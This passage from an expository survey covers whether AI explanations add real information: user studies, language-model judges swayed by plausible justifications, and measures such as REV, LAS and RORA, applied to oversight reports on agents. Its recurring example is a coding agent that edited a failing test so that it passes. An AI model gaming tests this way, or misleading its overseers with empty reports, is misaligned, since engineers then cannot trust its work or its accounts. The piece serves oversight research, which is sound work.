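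Averaged over the ten claims, 58 per cent of people moved towards the verdict when it came alone, 60 per cent when it came with a bad explanation and 69 per cent when it came with a plausible one. In the group given bad explanations, 42 per cent complained about the quality of the advice, yet between 41 and 79 per cent of the group moved towards the verdict, depending on the claim. How much people said they trusted the system was only weakly related to how far they moved.

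When the verdict was wrong, plausible explanations misled people the most. For three of the five claims with wrong verdicts, most people had been right at first. The verdict alone reversed none of these majorities, the bad explanations reversed one, and the plausible explanations reversed all three. People had no money at stake, so they may have been less careful than a reviewer would be.

Palod and colleagues gave high-school graduates eight difficult exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, each with an AI's answer. They asked whether each answer was right and paid participants for accuracy. Four of the answers were wrong. The table shows how often people accepted the answers, with 25 people in each condition.

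| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's reasoning trace | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of the trace | 66% | 51% |

The researchers' figures do not quite support their conclusion that only the arguments for and against really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw the reasoning trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, and their overall accuracy was the same, at 60.4 per cent. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgements, so a gap of seven points could easily be due to chance.

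People said that the one-sided argument helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83 per cent of cases, compared with 56.5 per cent for the reasoning trace. But a different model had written that argument after the answer existed, so it could have described how the first model reached the answer only by luck. People also accepted wrong answers most often when they were shown the one-sided argument.

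### Energy forecasts

In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) tested explanations from a procedure whose explanations had scored between 4.0 and 4.8 out of 5 in an earlier study for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. Each explanation tested described in prose a forecast of a French household's weekly electricity use and the figures for how much each input, such as the previous week's consumption, contributed to it.

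The study used two older language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, instead of human readers. They made 2,730 judgements about 60 weeks of forecasts. The table gives their accuracy and the odds ratio, which is above 1 if the odds of a correct answer were higher with the explanation.

| Task | Correct without the explanation | Correct with it | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge how large the forecast's error is | 41.7% | 39.2% | 0.83 |
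| The same task, in the experiment with a placebo | 45.0% | 47.9% | 1.26 |
| Predict how the forecast changes when inputs change | 53.3% | 57.9% | 1.37 |
| Judge the error after five worked examples | 36.4% | 40.5% | 1.86 |
| Recognise forecasts made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% | 0.32 |

The first four differences could all be due to chance. They do not show that the explanations were useless, since the plausible range for the worked examples (0.75 to 4.61) includes a large benefit. Finding much benefit would have been surprising, because the models already had the figures that the explanations put into words. A person who cannot read such figures might gain more from the prose.

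The placebo in the second experiment was an explanation written for a different week. Accuracy with the placebo was 45.8 per cent, almost the same as with no explanation. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.95 with the correct explanation and 3.90 with the placebo. The increase with the correct explanation is statistically clear but small, and the increase with the placebo is borderline (*p* = 0.051). In the first experiment, adding the explanation to the figures did not detectably raise confidence. Lukassen and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to the presence of text, which is a reasonable interpretation, although the evidence is weak.

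The last task produced the largest effect. The researchers altered the recent consumption figures so that the forecasts no longer made sense for the season, and the models identified half as many of these bad forecasts when given an explanation. They also called sound forecasts reliable slightly more often, 98.3 per cent of the time, up from 95.0. The odds of the answer "reliable" rose by a factor of about 3.1 for sound forecasts and 2.4 for corrupted ones. The explanations therefore seem to have made the models more likely to call any forecast reliable, without making them much worse at distinguishing sound forecasts from corrupted ones. This could still do harm in oversight, because a reviewer is there to catch the bad cases.

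### Empty explanations that failed to persuade

Several studies found that empty explanations had no effect or lowered trust. Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019), in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, analysed answers from 286 people who used a classifier to find offensive tweets. Some saw highlights on the words that had decided the classification, some saw highlights on random words and some saw no highlights. For a classifier that was right 76 per cent of the time, average trust was 2.6 out of 5 with either the true highlights or none, and 2.2 with random ones.

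People's stated trust did not match their behaviour. With a classifier that was right 97 per cent of the time, people who saw no highlights reported the most trust. Yet they gave up a correct judgement to follow the classifier's mistake in only 6 per cent of the possible cases, compared with 17 per cent for people who saw random highlights and 36 per cent for those who saw true ones. These percentages are rough because the classifier made only about one mistake per person.

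Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, by Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, people guessed whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer of them followed the AI when its explanations were plausible but unfaithful.

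In *Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, Ooge, Kato and Verbert used a placebic sentence much like those in the diet app. They told 12 pupils that Wiski, a mathematics platform, recommended an exercise "because this is what Wiski's algorithm calculated". These pupils trusted the platform no more than the 13 who got no explanation. Another 12, who saw a real explanation with a chart of how many attempts other pupils had needed, scored higher on a combined measure of trust. On a single question about trust, even the real explanation made no significant difference. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed an effect of the placebic sentence.

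A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), found the same disagreement more widely. About half of the studies that compared explanations with no explanation or a placebo found that explanations increased trust, and the others did not.

The studies probably disagree partly because they used different kinds of empty explanation. Readers can tell that randomly highlighted words are a bad explanation, since words like "the" and "on" obviously don't make a tweet offensive. The chess comment "This move is the most advantageous" is harder to fault because it is true. A restatement in an oversight report is like the chess comment, because an engineer who checks it against the log will find that it matches.

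The reader's knowledge of the task matters too. In the exam study, people who said they knew the answer to a problem judged correctly 80 per cent of the time without an explanation, compared with 47 per cent for those who could not solve it. General knowledge of computing may not be enough, since everyone in the diet study had an IT background. Sergeeva and colleagues found no effect of medical or computing expertise, but their study included very few experts.

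Readers may also find it easier to recognise an empty explanation when they can compare it with a real one. Aslanov and Guerra's students saw both kinds and rated real explanations above tautologies. In the chess and pension studies, each person saw only one kind. Someone who receives a single diagnosis of a failure can't compare the two kinds either.

### Informative explanations that helped

Explanations can still be useful. Chakraborty, Koelle and colleagues (2025), in *Explanation Format Does Not Matter; But Explanations Do*, had 213 people adjust the settings of a simulated egg cooker, starting from an AI system's imperfect recommendation. People cooked 29 per cent of their eggs perfectly without explanations and 54 per cent with them. A chart, a list of rules and a paragraph of text worked about equally well. Everyone cooked without explanations first, so practice may account for some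 of the gain. The explanations also gave narrow ranges for the settings to change, which helps people cook the egg even if they learn nothing about why those settings matter.

In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people two AI-written answers to the same question, one better supported than the other. People judged the better answer more trustworthy in 84 of 300 comparisons. After they saw truthful notes about each answer's sources or gaps, the number rose to 165. The note on the worse answer could state that the answer had "no traceable origin", so people had little to work out. Only 21 people took part, and six did more than half of the work. Still, the notes helped people trust the better answer because they contained true information that readers could not otherwise see.

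The form of the information can also matter. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw either no explanation, scores for how important each input was, a single altered case in which the model would have decided differently, or a range of such cases. Compared with no explanation, only the range of cases significantly improved both people's understanding of the model and the trust they showed in it. This fits Woodward's view that an explanation is better if it covers a wider range of changes.

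### Measures that can detect a restatement

Satisfaction is a poor measure of whether an explanation is useful. It did not separate placebic from actionable explanations in either study that compared them, though it can fall when an explanation is nonsense or annoying and rise because the user did well. Users' ratings of their own understanding have a similar weakness. According to Shymanski and colleagues, Michael Chromik and colleagues found in 2021 that these ratings dropped after users were tested on what they understood.

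Trust is also a poor measure of an explanation's usefulness, whether researchers ask users about it or count how often they follow the advice. An argument for a wrong answer can increase trust, and a good explanation of a system's faults ought to reduce it. Counting how often users follow advice is useful only when researchers know which advice was wrong and report the results for right and wrong advice separately, as in the exam study.

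Researchers can identify a restatement by giving people a task that requires information they did not already have, such as predicting what the system will do in unseen cases, correcting a fault, or applying what they learned to new problems without help. The pension study used the last of these, and its placebic explanations were no more useful than giving no explanation. Buçinca warns that someone who predicts a system well may not make better decisions with it, so the test should be as close as possible to the reader's actual job.

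For the coding agent that edited a failing test, that job is to stop the edits. Researchers could give one group of engineers only the log, a second group the log and Report 1, which cites only the agent's priority, and a third group the log and Report 3, which identifies the sentence about green tests. Each group would revise the task, and the researchers would count how often the agent still edited the test. Report 1 contains nothing the engineers couldn't get from the log, so any improvement in the second group would have to come from simply having a report.

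If a test measures only whether engineers correct the problem, a bare instruction can score well, as may have happened with the egg cooker. An engineer who reads only "delete line 12" would stop the edits without knowing why the line mattered. A second task, in which a differently worded sentence has the same effect, would show whether the engineers had learned the cause or only followed the instruction.

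## Can language-model judges tell an explanation from a restatement?

A team whose agents finish thousands of runs does not have time to test every report with engineers. Teams usually use a language-model judge instead, which is a language model that scores or compares texts. In principle, a judge needs only the report and a description of the behaviour to recognise a restatement. Recognising a false cause is harder, because the evidence against it may be in neither text.

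### How a judge is set up

A judge's prompt contains the text to assess, any supporting material and a rubric, a list of criteria with instructions for applying them. The judge returns a score, a pass or fail on each criterion, or a choice between two texts. The people who set up the judge then validate it by comparing its answers on a sample with human answers or known correct ones. Unlike the text-similarity scores that researchers used on outage reports, a judge can accept a correct cause in unfamiliar words. Developers also use judges' scores as rewards in training, so a judge's faults can spread to the models it grades.

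A rubric can penalise restatement directly. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) includes a prompt for grading a model's reasons for preferring one answer to another. A reason fails if it says only that the preferred answer is better or more accurate, and passes if it identifies the specific error in the other answer. The grader can apply this rule easily because the prompt includes the error. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026), a study of misinformation detection, uses a judge to score explanations from 1 to 5 for "informativeness", meaning whether they add knowledge beyond the claim being checked. A restatement should get a low score on this scale, but an invented cause could get a high one because it also adds something new.

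### What the judge can check

Suppose a judge reads Report 2, which blames the sentence about green tests, together with the log of the run. Now imagine two agents. One edited the test because of the sentence, and the other would have edited it anyway, out of a habit from training. If both left the same log in this run, the judge has the same input in both cases, so

P(score | report, log, sentence was a cause) = P(score | report, log, sentence was not a cause).

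The judge can confirm that the sentence was in the task and came before the edit, and it can reject a report that cites an instruction the log does not contain. Its general knowledge of how agents behave may help it guess which cause is more likely, but it would make the same guess about both agents. A more capable judge would have the same problem because it would lack the same evidence. For Report 3, the team could give the judge all sixty logs to count the edits.

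Judges should therefore find it easier to tell Report 1 from Report 2 than to tell a true version of Report 2 from a false one. Most experiments on judges test neither ability directly, but several test similar abilities.

### A true reason that does not help

Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, studied judges in a setting where the causes of a decision can be known exactly. Rule systems decide whether someone may open a document, run a piece of software or receive a public benefit, and language models increasingly write the explanations people get when they are refused. Arunkumar V rebuilt seven sets of rules, including the US rules for food assistance, student aid and public housing, as small programs and collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models.

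In one case, a family applying for public housing has assets above the $100,000 limit and also owns a home it could live in. Either fact alone disqualifies the family. In its explanation, the model Gemma-4-12B correctly wrote that the assets exceeded the limit and cited the right regulation. But if the family brought its assets under the limit and applied again, it would still be refused because of the home.

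An oracle, here a program that always gives the right answer, can detect this failure. The rule systems are small enough to run on every possible combination of facts. Let *x* be the case, *D* the decision, and Δ the set of facts that the explanation cites and the person may change. The explanation offers a way out, which Arunkumar V calls recourse validity, when

there is a case *y* that matches *x* on every fact outside Δ and has *D*(*y*) = allow.

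What the person is asking for stays fixed, because a student who wants one grant gains nothing from applying for a different one.

The same set-up shows when citing a single true reason is not enough. A reason is a minimal set of facts that guarantees refusal whatever the other facts are. Changing the cited facts can therefore reverse the refusal only if they include at least one fact from every reason. The family's reasons are {assets} and {home}, so an explanation that cites only the assets misses the home, which would still guarantee refusal if the assets changed.

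If all the reasons share a fact, citing any one of them is enough. This was true of one of the seven systems, where every reason involved the person's role. In the other six, no single reason was enough for 95 to 100 per cent of the refusals that had at least two reasons.

The housing case is an example of overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough to produce the outcome, so removing one changes nothing. An agent's behaviour can be overdetermined too. If the project's guidelines also required the tests to pass, deleting the sentence from the task might not reduce the edits, even if that sentence alone would have produced them.

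### Asking about truth and asking about the outcome

Arunkumar V had three models each judge 2,800 explanations of refusals that had several reasons. Each model received the case, the full rules and the explanation. On separate scales from 1 to 5, it rated whether the stated reasons were true, whether the request would succeed if the person changed exactly the facts named, and how good the explanation was overall for the person refused.

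The results use a measure called AUROC. Pick one explanation that offers a way out and one that does not, both at random. Then

AUROC = P(the valid one has the higher rating) + ½ P(the ratings are equal).

A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and a judge whose ratings carry no information has an AUROC of 0.5. For example, suppose a judge gives a 5 to 90 per cent of valid explanations and 80 per cent of invalid ones, and a 4 to the rest. Its AUROC is 0.9 × 0.2 + ½ (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.55, so its ratings barely distinguish valid explanations from invalid ones.

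| Judge | Rated 4 or 5 for true reasons | AUROC: are the reasons true? | AUROC: would the outcome change? | AUROC: overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 84% | 0.62 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 87% | 0.57 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.84 |

Most of the explanations gave a true reason, so the judges were mostly right to rate the reasons as true, but truth was the wrong thing to ask about. The judges were not good at assessing truth either. Their ratings were only slightly better than chance at identifying explanations that included a reason the rule system had recorded (AUROC 0.54 to 0.56).

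Asking about the outcome worked very well for two judges and poorly for the third, and without the oracle nobody could have told which judge to trust. The question is also almost the same as the oracle's definition of a valid explanation, and the judges could see the complete rules, so a good score mainly shows that a judge can apply written rules. When Gemma-4-31B had to write explanations without seeing the rules, the share that offered a way out fell from 97 to 58 per cent. Nobody has complete rules for a coding agent, so a judge that reads Report 2 can only guess whether deleting the sentence would have prevented the edit. This is still a better question to ask than whether the report is accurate.

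The good results for overall quality are surprising, since that question doesn't mention the outcome. The judges gave this rating immediately after the one about the outcome, so the earlier question may have prompted them. Arunkumar V checked this by asking GPT-6 Luna one question at a time for 700 of the explanations. Its AUROC for quality fell from 0.94 to 0.89, so the earlier question accounts for only a small part of the result.

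Most of the rest may come from completeness. Counting the facts an explanation cites gives an AUROC of 0.75, because someone who knows more of the reasons is more likely to be able to remove them all. A judge that rates fuller explanations higher would do well here without working out any outcome. This would also explain how Qwen3.8-27B could do better on quality than on the outcome. If completeness is the reason, the result may not carry over to oversight reports, where such a judge would also give high ratings to a long list of conditions that merely accompanied the behaviour.

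The study also does not cover pure restatement. The analysis excludes letters that say only that the application did not meet the requirements, because they cite no facts and recourse validity is therefore undefined for them.

### Explanations that sway the judge

An explanation can change a judge's verdict on the answer it accompanies. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave 14 models an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was right. They varied only the accompanying explanation. Of the 180 answers in the main test, 96 were wrong.

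The judges rejected 42.4 per cent of wrong answers on average when given no explanation, 29.7 per cent when given an ordinary justification, and 28.6 per cent when given step-by-step reasoning. Arguments built on 41 persuasion techniques, including threats, lowered the rejection rate no more than an ordinary justification did. An ordinary justification also reduced the share of right answers the judges rejected, from 23.3 to 12.6 per cent.

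Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out whether the judges had become worse at telling right from wrong or just more willing to accept. Let *W* be the share of wrong answers rejected, *R* the share of right answers rejected, and *z* the function that converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. Then

*d′* = *z*(*W*) − *z*(*R*) and *c* = ½ [*z*(*W*) + *z*(*R*)],

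where *d′* measures how well a judge separates wrong answers from right ones, and a lower *c* means that it accepts more readily. Putting the average rates above into these formulas, an ordinary justification moves *d′* only from about 0.54 to 0.61, but moves *c* from −0.46 to −0.84. The judges discriminated about as well as before and accepted much more. Their overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a team that looked only at accuracy would hardly notice.

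The effect varied widely between judges. It averaged about 20 points among the open models, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations. Knowing the answer gave only partial protection. On 70 easy questions, which the judges answered correctly 93 per cent of the time, persuasive arguments still reduced how often they rejected wrong answers from 84 to 77 per cent. Telling the judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not with every model.

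In one control condition, answers came with generic text that had the form of an explanation but no content specific to the question. This text made the judges slightly less willing to accept an answer. A judge that had called an answer "definitely incorrect" accepted it 10 per cent of the time when it came with generic text and 36 to 39 per cent of the time when it came with a plausible explanation. So the form of an explanation alone did not persuade these judges. But a restatement is usually specific to the question, and Cai and colleagues did not test sentences such as "The answer is 40 because the chart shows 40", which mentions the chart and the number.

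### Irrelevant cues and missing steps

A judge usually has to justify its score, and its justification can explain as little as the report it is grading. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had five small open models compare two summaries of a document. In most of the experiments, the same model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so they were similar in quality. The researchers then added labels attributing one summary to a language model and the other to older software.

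When the researchers showed the judges false labels and then revealed the true ones, the judges changed their verdicts in 76 to 85 per cent of cases. In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. Between 30 and 55 per cent of the judges' explanations then contained language that matched the padding, such as praising the extra length as "detail". Asking the judges to reason through accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding raised the share to between 48 and 70 per cent. A rubric can evidently give a judge more ways to justify a preference it has for another reason.

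A different procedure worked much better. The judge first wrote notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that supported them. It then had to base its scores on those notes alone, and could not change them. With this procedure, verdicts changed after the reveal in only 5 to 22 per cent of cases, and 15 to 26 per cent of explanations matched the padding. The procedure would be easy to adopt for oversight reports, but quoting the log can only keep a judge to what was recorded. It cannot reveal a cause that the log does not contain.

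Some of the results are hard to interpret. True labels moved judges given the plain prompt towards the summary the label favoured, but false labels did not, which is odd if the labels alone caused the shift. Tapwal and colleagues also report that the judges' explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1 even when the verdict stayed the same. Two unrelated texts should score about 0.5 on that scale, so these explanations would have to differ more than unrelated texts do. The study gives no confidence intervals, and larger models may behave differently.

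Judges also overlook missing steps. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) started with 450 mathematical solutions in which people had approved every step. When they replaced one step with an illogical one, three judges flagged the illogical step in 83 to 95 per cent of cases, but also flagged 10 to 30 per cent of sound steps. When the researchers deleted 70 per cent of the steps in the middle part of each solution, the judges still gave it an average of about 3 out of 4 for completeness.

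Some of that generosity may be justified, because a reader can often fill in routine algebra. The reference scores also came from GPT-4.1, which was one of the three judges. Still, the pattern resembles what Cruz and Lombrozo found in human readers, who overlooked the gap in a circular explanation when jargon hid it. A restatement omits the cause but contains no illogical step for a judge to catch.

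### Agreement with people

The most favourable evidence comes from software debugging. Porbeck, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity*, had three inexpensive models explain why programs failed their tests, judge the explanations and then repair the programs. To validate the judges, 12 people, mostly computer science graduate students, marked 24 explanations as pass or fail on four criteria, with a short description of the real root cause to refer to. The table gives averages over the three judges.

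| Criterion | Passed by people | Passed by judges | Judges agreed with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Gives a clear causal chain | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| Suggests usable next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Is brief | 58% | 90% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that judges are a reliable proxy for people on the first three criteria, where agreement is high. But people passed most explanations on those criteria, so a judge that passed every explanation without reading it would have agreed with them 91, 78 and 90 per cent of the time, and none of the three judges did better.

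Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect from the two pass rates by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

For the causal chain, the three judges' agreement was 71, 75 and 77 per cent, the same as would be expected from the pass rates alone. Kappa is therefore about zero. On the other two criteria it ranges from zero to about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

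The sample contained hardly any bad causal explanations, so this does not mean that the judges cannot recognise one. The published figures imply that at least half of the raters passed each of the 24 explanations on each of these three criteria. The raters also often disagreed, and were unanimous about the causal chain for only four explanations. A useful validation would have to include explanations that people clearly reject.

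Higher scores were associated with more successful repairs. Porbeck and colleagues varied how much information the models had, and compared explanations in the top and bottom quarters by total score. In the largest set of trials, DeepSeek-V3.2 repaired the program in 89 per cent of attempts with top-quarter explanations, 34 per cent with bottom-quarter ones and 50 per cent with none. In the same order, the figures were 71, 38 and 42 per cent for Grok-4.1-fast, and 58, 35 and 31 per cent for gpt-5-mini. Scores on the criteria about causes and next steps were more closely related to success than scores for readability or brevity.

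This is encouraging, since a repair is a much better test of an explanation than a reader's approval. But there were only 12 bugs, all small and easy to reproduce, and easier bugs are easier both to explain and to repair. The difference between the top and bottom quarters could therefore arise even if the explanations had no effect on the repairs. Comparing good and bad explanations of the same bug would help to separate the effect of the explanation from the difficulty of the bug. The researchers also counted a repair as successful if the failing test then passed, so a repair that hard-coded the expected answer could have counted.

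In other studies, how closely language-model judges match people varies. *Causal Scaffolding for Physical Reasoning* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.82 between GPT-5.4 and a trained annotator on explanations of physical events. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques for Explaining ECtHR Case Outcome* (2026), language-model judges reached at best fair agreement with a legal expert (a kappa between 0.2 and 0.4) on whether the passages offered to explain a court's decision were sufficient. That study covered only 30 documents, and its estimates are very uncertain. The explanations of physical events referred to an explicit causal graph, which may have given the judge and the annotator something definite to check, but nothing comparable exists for most legal decisions or most agents.

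### Grading against an expert's answer

Another way to help a judge is to give it an expert's explanation and ask whether the new one matches. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, using an agent that investigates the internals of small language models. In one task, a model completes a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to somebody. The agent ran experiments on the components involved and described what each one did. The judge, GPT-5, then matched each description to one of the explanations human researchers had published for that task.

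The agent appeared competitive with the experts across six tasks, but Haklay and colleagues found several reasons to distrust the result. One was that the experts' answers were sometimes doubtful. For example, one publication had described a component as attending to the previous token, but in 150 passages of ordinary text the component gave that token the most attention only 42 per cent of the time. An agent that noticed this would lose marks for disagreeing with the expert's answer.

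The agent might also have memorised the answers. The model behind it, Claude Opus 4.1, could list the components in the Mary and John task and their functions without running any experiments, and GPT-5 showed signs of having memorised them too. Haklay and colleagues tested how much this mattered by mixing random noise into the experimental results. Performance dropped substantially once noise made up more than 70 per cent of the mixture, so the agent was not relying on memory alone. It may have performed well with less noise because it had memorised the answers or because the pattern was still detectable.

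Matching also doesn't measure how a system reached its explanation. A simpler system that read one fixed set of results and ran no experiments of its own scored about as well as the agent, which had tested and revised its hypotheses. The format makes guessing easier too, since one task had only two published explanations to choose from and a random guess would be right half the time.

Haklay and colleagues propose a check that needs no expert. If two components do the same job, exchanging their internal weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. This tests whether the agent has grouped the components correctly, but a correct group would pass even if the agent's description of its job were wrong or empty.

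For incident reports, the expert's answer is usually the root cause an engineer wrote down. If the engineer only restated the symptom, as Google did in most of its statement about late email, a judge that follows its instructions will reward a report for restating it too.

### The lack of a direct test

No published experiment appears to have given judges pairs of texts matched in length, tone and detail, where one restates a behaviour and the other offers a cause. The generic text in the study by Cai and colleagues comes closest, but its judges assessed the answer, not the explanation. The prompt in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* includes an instruction to reject one kind of empty reason, but that is not evidence that judges follow it well.

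*Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024), an older study, counted restatements without using a judge. It classed an explanation as tautological if it contained a single step of inference and introduced no concept beyond those in the premise and conclusion. About 2 per cent of the explanations in the study met this definition. The method would catch "the agent edited the test because it altered the test", but it would probably miss Report 1, since "put passing above fixing" introduces the idea of a priority. The true share of restatements may therefore have been higher. Restatements that add a new concept in this way are also the ones most likely to deceive people.

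A direct test would take fairly little effort. Researchers could take agent runs whose causes are already known from reruns and write three reports on each: one that restates the behaviour, one that gives the true cause, and one that gives a false but plausible cause. If the judges saw only the log and one report, we would expect a capable judge to mark down the restatement but have much more trouble telling the true cause from the false one. Reports 1 and 2 would be a suitable pair to start with, because the reruns in Report 3 have already shown which of them a team should act on.

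## How can one measure what an explanation adds?

A judge can grade an explanation by reading it, but one can also measure how much the explanation improves a prediction. If a model predicts an answer just as well from a restatement alone as it does with the explanation added, the explanation should score zero. Researchers developed most of these scores on short questions with known answers, such as common-sense quizzes, so oversight reports need a somewhat different version.

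### A score that sets restatements at zero

Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2022), in *REV*, start from a vacuous rationale, a sentence that only joins the question and the answer. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous rationale is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator". The method has three steps:

1. Turn the question *x* and the answer *y* into a vacuous rationale *b*.
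2. Train two predictors on questions with correct answers and human-written explanations. The predictor *g′* sees only *b*, and the predictor *g* sees both *b* and the explanation *r*.
3. For a new explanation, compare the probabilities that the two predictors give to *y*.

The score is the difference between the logarithms of these probabilities:

REV(*x*, *y*, *r*) = −log *g′*[*b*](*y*) + log *g*[*r*, *b*](*y*).

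The score is positive if the explanation makes the answer more probable than the vacuous rationale alone does, zero if it makes no difference, and negative if it makes the answer less probable.

In an invented example, *g′* gives "refrigerator" a probability of 0.5. Adding a paraphrase of the vacuous rationale leaves the probability at 0.5, so the paraphrase scores log₂(0.5/0.5) = 0 bits. Adding the explanation that mushrooms spoil quickly unless they are cold raises the probability to 0.8, so the explanation scores log₂(0.8/0.5), or about 0.68 bits. An explanation that lowered the probability to 0.25 would score −1 bit.

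Both predictors receive a sentence that already contains the answer, so whatever it gives away raises both probabilities and largely cancels out. The predictors also do not receive the question, so *g′* has to guess which words in the sentence are the answer.

This works only while *g′* remains uncertain, because the score cannot exceed −log *g′*[*b*](*y*). If the vacuous rationale alone raises the probability to 0.95, even a perfect explanation can add only about 0.07 bits. This limit may have affected Chen and colleagues' results on a task where a model decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The vacuous rationale has to state which of the three holds, although they paraphrased it so that the predictors could not learn a fixed template. Human explanations averaged only 0.08 on this task, compared with 0.79 on common-sense questions. Chen and colleagues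 attribute the low score to the explanations, many of which just follow a pattern like "A implies B", but the vacuous rationale may also have left little to add.

On 230 of the common-sense questions, REV ranked four sources of explanations in the same order as human raters did, while two older scores reversed the last two. REV also matched people's judgements 80 per cent of the time on whether explanations by GPT-3 supported the answer. Those explanations came from a collection chosen for its quality, so a score that was always positive might have matched them about as often.

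Individual scores can be badly wrong. In one example, the question was what is likely to happen if you do housework all day, and the answer was "get tired". A model wrote little more than that this happens if you are getting tired, yet its explanation scored 1.36, well above the average for human explanations. This is probably because the explanation repeats the question, which helps the predictor work out which part of the vacuous rationale is the answer, even though a reader who has seen the question learns nothing.

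### Explanations that give the answer away

An explanation leaks if someone could get the answer from it without seeing the question. "The answer is refrigerator" leaks and explains nothing, but it would greatly improve anyone's predictions.

Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed an earlier correction for this. They used a small language model as a simulator, which tries to predict what another model answered. The simulator makes one prediction from the question, one from the explanation and one from both together. If it is right from the explanation alone, the explanation counts as leaking. The explanation's own score is 1 if it turns a wrong prediction from the question into a right one, −1 if it does the opposite, and 0 otherwise. The leakage-adjusted score is then

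LAS = ½ (average score of leaking explanations + average score of the others).

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak and improve the simulator's accuracy by 30 percentage points, while the other ten do not leak and make no difference. The plain average is 27 points, but LAS is 15 because it weights the two groups equally.

Hase and colleagues do not treat leaking as a fault in itself. By their test, about 85 per cent of human explanations for common-sense questions leaked, as did about 97 per cent of those for sentence pairs. After the adjustment, human explanations still improved predictions by 14.7 and 4.3 points respectively. The adjustment can also reveal a problem that is not visible from accuracy alone. Given one model's explanations, the simulator correctly predicted 93.7 per cent of that model's answers about sentence pairs, but LAS was −15.8 because the explanations that did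 not leak tended to mislead it.

To check the simulator, three of the researchers did the same task on 600 cases. Their results agreed with the simulator's on leakage in 468 cases, but agreed much less on which explanations helped. Of the 159 explanations that had helped the simulator, only 50 helped the researchers, and 104 made no difference to them, often because a person could predict the answer from the question alone.

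Crowdworkers' ratings had no clear relation to LAS. The best predictor of a high rating was that the explanation gave the answer away, which is one more reason not to use readers' approval to measure what an explanation adds.

LAS has a serious weakness for catching restatements. It limits how much the leaking explanations count as a group, but within that group a restatement gets full credit for improving predictions. If every explanation leaks, the score is undefined because one of the two averages has no cases.

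### Removing the leak

Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, try to stop the predictor from using the leak at all:

1. A very simple model learns to predict the answer from the explanation alone. It is too weak to follow much reasoning, so the words it relies on are probably the ones that give the answer away.
2. Another model rewrites those words to suit each possible answer and leaves the rest mostly unchanged. The correct answer stays the same, so the rewritten words no longer reliably indicate it.
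3. A predictor trains on all these versions, with a penalty for relying on clues that work in some versions and not in others.

The final score is the average of

log *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*) − log *p*₀(*y* | *x*),

where *p* comes from this predictor and *p*₀ from one that sees only the question. Both predictors see the question, so repeating it should not earn anything. Jiang and colleagues found that restating the question scored 0.436 on REV, more than human explanations averaged on either of their two main datasets.

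The researchers tested the scores on yes-or-no questions, such as whether Chuck Norris could ride a horse. The human-written explanation lists three facts: he is a person, horses are bigger than people, and people can ride horses. They also made three versions that leak the answer. A good score should be about equal for the first two rows of the table and near zero for the last two.

| Explanation | REV | LAS | Gain without correction | RORA |
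|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human explanation | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.121 | 0.115 |
| Human explanation plus the answer | 0.145 | Undefined | 0.673 | 0.119 |
| Question and answer joined in a sentence | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.505 | 0.043 |
| The answer alone | 0.147 | Undefined | 0.673 | 0.038 |

Only RORA comes close to measuring what an explanation adds. Stating the answer earns an uncorrected gain of 0.673, almost all of the ln 2 ≈ 0.693 gained by learning the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. REV is limited by its ceiling here, because "Chuck Norris could ride a horse" already gives the answer.

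Jiang and colleagues also had people rate how much explanations by four language models added beyond the question and answer. RORA's correlation with these ratings was 0.36, compared with 0.05 for REV. Both RORA and the uncorrected gain ranked the four models in the same order as people did. The correction therefore matters more for catching restatements than for comparing models that all attempt a real explanation.

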